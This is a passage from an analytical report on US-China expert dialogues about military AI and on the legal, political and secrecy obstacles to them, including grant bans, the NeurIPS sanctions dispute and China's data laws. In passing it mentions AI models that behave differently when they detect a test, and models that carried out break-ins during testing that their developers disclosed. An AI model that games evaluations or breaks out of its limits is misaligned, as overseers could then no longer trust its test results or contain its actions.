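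Presidents also influence the experts. In November 2025 the teams met in Dubai and discussed AI and nuclear weapons, "building on the consensus" that the presidents had reached in Lima, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### Where the remarks of November 2026 came from

By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Several people had proposed something similar:

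- In December 2020, Fu and Allen reported that both teams wanted AI weapons to operate under "appropriate human oversight or control".
- In March 2026, a spokesman for China's defence ministry said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, as Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports.
- In May 2026, the analysts at CNAS urged Trump to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons when he met Xi.
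- In June 2026, Sun suggested in the report by Xiao and colleagues that the two countries extend the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons.
- In September 2026, an American and a Chinese author published their views together in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026).

Kahl had also proposed a narrower promise in his reply to Sisson. During routine peacetime encounters, such as when one country's fighter jets intercept another's aircraft, a human would have to authorise any use of weapons. This is more precise than anything Bessent announced because it specifies when the rule applies and what the human must do.

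The experts therefore had the idea first, but both governments already held the same view. China's defence ministry had stated its position eight months earlier, and the Pentagon's directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". So Trump and Xi could have agreed on a general principle without hearing of the dialogue.

The American half of the glossary already defined "meaningful human control" as requiring operators to make informed and conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and be properly trained with a weapon designed and tested for effective control. The Chinese half notes that the phrase is "not an official military term" and takes it to mean that humans confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target, before a strike. A negotiator who knew both definitions could have asked whether a person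 must confirm each target or only approve the operation. Bessent's three versions of the agreement leave this question open, which suggests that the experts' vocabulary had not reached him, or that he didn't want to use it.

The people in charge had also changed. Treasury Secretary Bessent and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the official talks of 2026. Several of the best-known American experts made their careers in other parts of government and under Democratic presidents. Kahl served in Biden's Pentagon, and Hass worked for Barack Obama on Xi's state visit. They know diplomats and defence officials but have no obvious way to reach a Republican Treasury secretary. The Chinese experts may have been better placed, though He Lifeng usually deals with the economy.

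Public accounts of the dialogue name several members who came from government, but none who took a government post afterwards. Meserole, for example, now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Members may still advise officials in private, but no official seems to have credited them with the Shenzhen understanding, which Bessent presented as an achievement of Trump's trip.

The September agreement on a channel for AI incidents is closer to the experts' advice. Xiao had recommended better communication about major incidents, and Kahl had proposed standard procedures for when AI-enabled military systems cause unintended effects. But a hotline is an obvious remedy, and other think tanks were asking for one. The channel's usefulness will depend on definitions and message formats, which the experts have worked on and officials apparently have not.

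### Do joint papers come before the meetings?

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue doesn't seem to depend on joint scientific research. Of the 17 people on the Chinese list, only one, Liu Wei, heads a technical laboratory, which studies how people work with computers. Most of the others specialise in international relations, law or military strategy, so they are unlikely to have met their American counterparts by writing papers on machine learning. Members publish with the other side, but the glossary and the paired essays came out years after the first meeting.

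The scientists' meetings are a better place to look for an effect of co-authorship. In May 2024 Bengio, Yao and more than 20 others published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal *Science*, calling on governments to prepare for very powerful AI and on companies to spend more on safety. They had posted a first version online in October 2023, the same month as the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. They must have been working on it for some time, so the meeting probably didn't lead to the article, and the article was published too late to have led to the meeting. More likely, the same group of worried scientists was behind both.

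The article is also a poor test of whether ordinary research leads to diplomacy, because its authors came together to influence policy, not to improve a translation program or a vision system. Yao had built his reputation in the United States and taught at Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. His years in the United States may have done more to connect him with Western scientists than any joint paper.

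The one visible link between the article and the discussion of military AI is Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of public policy who co-wrote the article. Nine months after it appeared in *Science*, he spoke about China's AI industry over dinner at the twelfth Brookings-Tsinghua round, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025). But he also sat on the academic committee of the Tsinghua centre that co-hosted the event, which explains his invitation at least as well as the article does.

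The Singapore Consensus followed its conference, so it is another case of a meeting leading to a joint text. Nobody appears to have checked whether the scientists at these meetings had already written technical papers together. Until someone does, the visible order of events better supports the idea that meetings lead to joint papers than the reverse.

### The limits that members admit

The experts are mostly modest about what they can do. Schneider says that nobody in the dialogue can speak directly for either military. She adds that the Pentagon has published its policies on AI in war, so the Americans can discuss those, but as of January 2025 they were still waiting for comparable documents from China.

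Most of the military participants the organisers name are retired or former officials. They include the two Chinese colonels and Tucker Hamilton, who used to run AI testing for the US Air Force. The unidentified Chinese members may include serving officers, but outsiders can't tell. A retired colonel can explain how an army thinks about automation, but he probably can't say what software its air defence units will use next year, and he can't promise anything on its behalf.

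Officials do attend some other unofficial meetings. In August 2026, representatives of Chinese government agencies joined think tanks and the Asia Society in Beijing to discuss AI, trade and political trust, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). A different group met in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes its members as influential experts with close ties to their governments.

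Such ties bring back Yaqi Li's doubts about independence. His example is a Chinese research network on AI safety, founded in February 2025, that includes two agencies with direct links to the government. For arms control, however, an official line may be more useful than an independent opinion, provided the listener knows which one they are hearing.

Unofficial meetings also suffer when relations between the governments worsen. Xiao told the Brookings audience that new sanctions made the discussions harder and that political tension had limited their progress. She believes the experts have nonetheless come to trust one another. Edelman stresses that their governments do not trust each other and that the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" instead. Both may be right, which would mean that trust has not spread far beyond the experts who take part.

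Some experts now see official talks as indispensable. At another Brookings event, in October 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings said it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He would begin by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured technical exchanges on testing, such as how to examine a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage and replied, "The short answer is no." He thought the two countries lacked the data for such talks and saw the risks too differently.

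## What stands in the way: laws, secrecy and political mistrust

If Americans and Chinese see the risks of military AI as differently as Lewis believes, their experts need time together to find out why. Laws, secrecy and political quarrels limit that time, but they interfere at different stages between joint research and a safer rivalry. A ban on grant money stops scientists before they meet. When governments suspend negotiations, scientists can still meet, but there are no talks for their advice to inform.

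### American research funding

The oldest of the American rules, the Wolf Amendment, concerns space research. In 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral work with China or any Chinese-owned company unless a law specifically authorised it. Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman behind the amendment, wanted to keep American technology away from a space programme with close military ties, and he also objected to China's human rights record. Congress has kept renewing the ban in its yearly spending laws.

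The amendment soon hindered diplomacy as well as science. In May 2011 John Holdren, who directed the White House science office, met Chinese officials for talks in Washington. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that his office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. The Justice Department thought that Congress could not constitutionally forbid such diplomacy. A restriction on research funding can therefore also obstruct the fourth link, where officials agree on norms, if it covers the office that would hold the talks.

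In 2013 NASA turned away Chinese nationals who wanted to attend an astronomy conference at one of its centres in California, and some American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf then told NASA that his amendment mainly restricted bilateral meetings, and NASA reconsidered the applications.

On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, proposed a much broader ban as part of an overhaul of the rules for all federal grants (Federal Register, 2026). The proposed section 200.220 would bar spending federal award money on joint work or agreements that involve a covered foreign country or entity, even if other countries also take part. The ban would apply to travel and overheads, so an American professor could not use a federal grant to fly to a joint workshop in Beijing.

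A covered country is one that American law designates as a foreign adversary or a "country of particular concern", or that faces sanctions or restrictions on national security grounds. China is a designated foreign adversary. Covered entities include any body that such a country owns or controls, which presumably includes nearly all of China's large universities, because the state runs them. An agency head could allow an exception after deciding that the work poses no risk to national security and serves the national interest. Researchers could still work with Chinese partners if the money came from elsewhere, such as a private foundation.

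OMB argues that the Wolf Amendment covers only a few agencies, and that a single standard for all agencies would reduce the risk to national security. It also wants to stop grant holders from arranging their funding to get round restrictions. The joint papers with Chinese defence laboratories give this argument some support. But the rule would treat a paper on missile alloys the same as one on detecting earthquakes, unless an official made an exception.

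*OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) describes the main objections to the proposal. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science points out that a single Chinese member could force American grant holders to leave a multinational project, and some physics collaborations have more than a thousand partners. Cole Donovan, who directs the group's policy work, thinks the definition could even cover allies, since Washington restricted chip exports to 17 European Union countries at the end of the Biden administration. He expects universities to cut back on foreign work rather than ask for exceptions. The group also fears that grant-funded research would lose the export-control exemption that lets scientists exchange and publish their results freely.

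The Association of American Universities (2026), which represents 69 research universities, told the Office of Management and Budget that parts of the overhaul exceeded the office's legal authority and would discourage collaborations that American science and national security need. The association asked for a new draft and at least a year to prepare.

In September Congress barred OMB from finalising the rule before 11 December 2026. AIBS, an association of biologists that campaigns against the rule, warns that OMB will be free to go ahead after that date unless Congress extends the block. It also says other agencies are already writing parts of the proposal into their own policies. An extension that bound only OMB might therefore leave some of the restrictions in place at those agencies.

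On 8 July 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic computer science at American universities, announced a narrower ban covering partners on 12 government lists of restricted organisations. According to Ohio State University, senior researchers on an NSF project may not collaborate on it with a listed organisation, or hold a post with one or take research money from one while the award lasts. Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won't Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026) notes that the lists include Nanjing University and the University of Science and Technology of China.

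The US National Science Foundation (NSF) considers its current policies insufficient to deal with the risks, according to the law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026). *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, called the ban "commendable and commonsense" and wants other agencies to copy it. China's Science and Technology Daily criticized the ban under the headline *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026).

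The ban is a sharp change for NSF, which used to judge such projects case by case. Two years earlier Rebecca Keiser, then its head of research security and now its chief of staff, said that the country could not keep its lead in science "if we are fixated on achieving zero risk" (Mervis 2026, *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*).

NSF had not defined "collaboration" when the University of Kentucky advised its researchers on the policy. The university thought NSF was interpreting the word broadly and that co-authorship might count. Grant holders will have to certify that they comply, and a false certification can lead to a lawsuit for three times the government's losses. University lawyers will therefore probably treat doubtful cases as forbidden.

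| | Wolf Amendment | OMB proposal | NSF plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money covered** | All spending by NASA and the White House science office | Grants and similar awards from federal agencies | NSF awards |
| **Partners covered** | China and Chinese-owned companies | Adversaries, other restricted countries and bodies they control | Organisations on 12 lists, and their employees |
| **Multinational projects** | Allowed | Banned if a covered partner takes part | Depends on how NSF defines collaboration |
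| **State in early December 2026** | In force | On hold until 11 December | Due in the fiscal year that began on 1 October |

The NSF ban is the least clear of the three. The University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page reports that NSF had begun to include the restrictions before the policy fully took effect. According to AIBS, NSF has since dropped draft provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal, but it is uncertain whether this affects the listed institutions.

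All three rules break the first link, contact through joint research. OMB's proposal would have the widest effect, because it would apply even to Chinese universities that have done nothing to be put on a list.

### The NeurIPS dispute

Researchers can also meet at conferences, without a joint grant. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, the AI conference whose papers several studies of American-Chinese collaboration have counted, came close to excluding part of China's AI industry. They reversed themselves within the week:

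- **23 March:** The NeurIPS Foundation, a Californian non-profit, published its handbook for 2026. The foundation stated that American law forbade it to provide services such as peer review to sanctioned institutions, and it linked to a government search tool. NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).
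- **25 March:** The China Computer Federation, an academic society, asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference or review for it.
- **26 March:** Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no connection to a listed institution, announced that she would not review papers either, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports.
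- **27 March:** The China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) ended its funding for travel to the conference. The association also stopped counting the conference's 2026 papers as leading achievements in applications for its own projects. Soon afterwards, according to Baptista of Reuters, NeurIPS apologised and withdrew the broad restriction.

In the apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to exclude more people than the law required. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) explains that the search tool combined lists with very different legal effects. Americans may not do business with anyone on the Specially Designated Nationals list, which the US Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers. A second list, which includes Huawei, only bars Americans from trading the listed companies' securities.

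The revised clause in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* excludes only people and organisations on the first list and those affiliated with them. It attributes the list to the State Department instead of the Treasury, which keeps it, so the organisers may still be unsure of the law. That would be understandable, because no court has decided whether peer review counts as a forbidden service. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to ask permission to edit papers from embargoed countries.

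Chinese pressure probably hastened the apology, since NeurIPS depends on Chinese researchers for many of its papers and reviews. But researchers elsewhere had also protested, and the law had never required the parts that NeurIPS withdrew. NASA made a similar mistake in 2013.

The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the association did not lift its measures after the apology. The measures were narrower than some reports suggested. They applied only to the association's own funding, and it still recognised the academic influence of papers that Chinese societies had fairly evaluated. Even so, a Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many of his colleagues would not submit papers because they feared people at home would think it "politically incorrect". Although NeurIPS restored their formal access in four days, they were still not confident that it would last. That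 confidence is part of the second link, shared knowledge and trust.

Sanctions can also affect other pairs of rival powers. In January 2026 another leading conference, ICLR, accepted a paper connected with a sanctioned Russian institute and chose it for a talk. In April the organisers rejected it because of the sanctions, according to BestHub's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions* (2026), which relies on a social media post.

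Researchers whose papers are accepted at an international conference may still be unable to meet their foreign colleagues there. Chinese researchers submitted the most papers to the 2026 IJCAI conference, but visa problems kept many authors away, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Databases still record these papers, even though their authors didn't meet foreign colleagues at the conference.

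### Chinese restrictions

The Chinese government also limits contact, usually with less public explanation. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal China's progress in AI, or that Washington might detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. These briefings might help expert advice reach the government, but they make candid conversation during the visits less likely.

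Chinese law makes it risky to share data. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations need official approval to send "important data" abroad, and they often can't tell in advance what officials will consider important. In 2024 regulators exempted data produced in academic cooperation, but only if it contains no personal information or important data. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security and interests, even if they aren't state secrets.

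Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants to give American colleagues a record of a civilian drone that ignored its operator. The record would help define what counts as an AI incident, but it might also include the drone's radio frequencies or pictures of a port. The engineer who sends it takes a personal risk mostly for other people's benefit.

The state can also decide what scientists may publish. In April 2020 CNN reported that two Chinese universities had posted, and later removed, notices requiring official approval for papers on the origin of the coronavirus. If officials handled a serious AI accident in the same way, Chinese experts might know the cause but be unable to tell anyone abroad. Meselson's experience with the Sverdlovsk doctors suggests that a foreign visitor could then badly misjudge the evidence.

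American scientists face some of this pressure too. The Association of American Universities objects that OMB's overhaul would restrict how they communicate their findings. But they can criticise the proposal openly and have persuaded Congress to delay it, whereas Chinese scholars can't challenge the counter-espionage law in this way.

### Personal risk

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to combat economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It won some serious convictions, including that of a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft engine technology. But prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese posts or grants, which is not espionage. In 2021 MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases and found that almost nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage and only about a quarter of all defendants had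 been found guilty. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest in January 2021.

When the US Justice Department ended the China Initiative, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said he had found no sign that prejudice had driven the cases, but he accepted that grouping them under that name had created a harmful impression of bias.

Researchers were still afraid after the programme ended. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent in the United States in the programme's last months and just after it ended. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 65% worried about collaborating with China. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

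Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China in 2026 that colleagues still wondered whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. In his experience there were "very few, if any" joint projects. That understates collaboration across the field, since the previous NeurIPS had 141 joint papers, but a count of papers leaves out projects that people were too nervous to propose. The same article cites Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who found that American-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. The China Initiative could have contributed to the decline, but so could the pandemic, which began soon after the peak.

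Policy experts also risk detention. In December 2018, days after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request, China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, a think tank. China held him for more than 1,000 days. Because of the same dispute, Chinese officials later feared that Washington might detain their AI researchers.

American officials have kept some Chinese policy experts out of the country. In April 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had cancelled or reviewed the visas of as many as 30 Chinese scholars over suspected links to intelligence agencies. One was Zhu Feng, a specialist in international relations at Nanjing University. People with careers like Kovrig's and Zhu's usually take part in expert dialogues. The FBI is most likely to suspect the Chinese scholars who can best carry a message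 to their government.

### Political freezes

On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it was putting off further talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023, after a gap of almost five years. The ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which it said had spoiled the political atmosphere. The US State Department accused China of following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while there were other problems in the relationship.

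More contact between scientists would hardly have prevented this, because neither government had misunderstood a technical question. Beijing objected to the arms sales, so it stopped talks that Washington wanted. That broke the fourth link but not the earlier ones. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams still published their glossary the following month, and Biden and Xi still issued the Lima statement in November. Beijing may have found a limited promise about AI easier to accept than negotiations over its growing nuclear arsenal.

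China had similarly cancelled talks between military commanders and meetings on safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. This is a bad precedent for the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. The channel would be most useful during a crisis over Taiwan, which is also when China has been most inclined to cut off contact.

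### Classified work and private companies

Military secrecy limits what scientists can learn from one another even when politics allows them to meet. An engineer who tests a targeting system for an army can't tell a foreign colleague how often it picks the wrong vehicle. Americans with security clearances must report close and continuing contact with foreigners, which gives them a reason to avoid it. Scientists who are free to attend a dialogue therefore tend to know less about current weapons, and officials can easily dismiss their advice by citing information the participants haven't seen. This weakens both the second and third links.

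Companies own most of the leading models, but public accounts of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue mention few if any of their engineers. Commercial secrecy is one likely reason. Another is American export law, which can treat explaining controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. The exemption for research meant for publication doesn't help a company that does not plan to publish. Some firms have also distanced themselves from China as a matter of policy. Anthropic, for example, announced in September 2025 that it would no longer serve majority Chinese-owned companies.

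The absence of companies matters for the incident channel because a developer will often notice a dangerous malfunction before any government does. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, themselves disclosed the break-ins by models they were testing. Diplomats can agree on what an alert should contain, but they may have nothing to send unless a company promptly tells them what happened.

### Which obstacles would also stop narrow expert talks

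The funding rules would affect ordinary joint research far more than expert dialogues. Private donors pay for the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings, and OMB's proposal would not restrict private money. Rules on who may submit papers to NeurIPS also don't affect a dialogue among former officials.

Technical talks are more exposed. A meeting on how to inspect chips without revealing secrets needs computer scientists, and many in the United States have NSF grants. If NSF defines collaboration broadly, writing a report with someone from a listed university could endanger an unrelated grant. Ohio State University describes the ban on collaboration as applying to NSF-funded projects, but the University of Kentucky's summary includes no such limit. NSF could remove much of this risk by exempting expert dialogues on safety and verification.

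Travel advice, visa refusals and the fear of arrest obstruct both joint research and expert talks, but they can do more damage to the talks, which rely on a few people. Somebody else can present a paper if one of several thousand joint authors has to stay at home, but a dialogue may lose its best route to Chinese commanders if Beijing stops a retired colonel whom the army trusts from attending. Video calls are a poor substitute because few people would discuss the failures of a military system on a line that an intelligence service might be monitoring.

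Private meetings can continue during a political freeze, as they did in 2024, but the freeze keeps officials from acting on the results. Secrecy is a more lasting obstacle because it continues even when relations improve. Experts can partly work around it by studying hypothetical accidents, as Schneider's war games do, or by testing inspection methods on commercial chips that both countries already own. They would still have to persuade each army that its own systems fail in the same ways, and only people with access to those systems can check.
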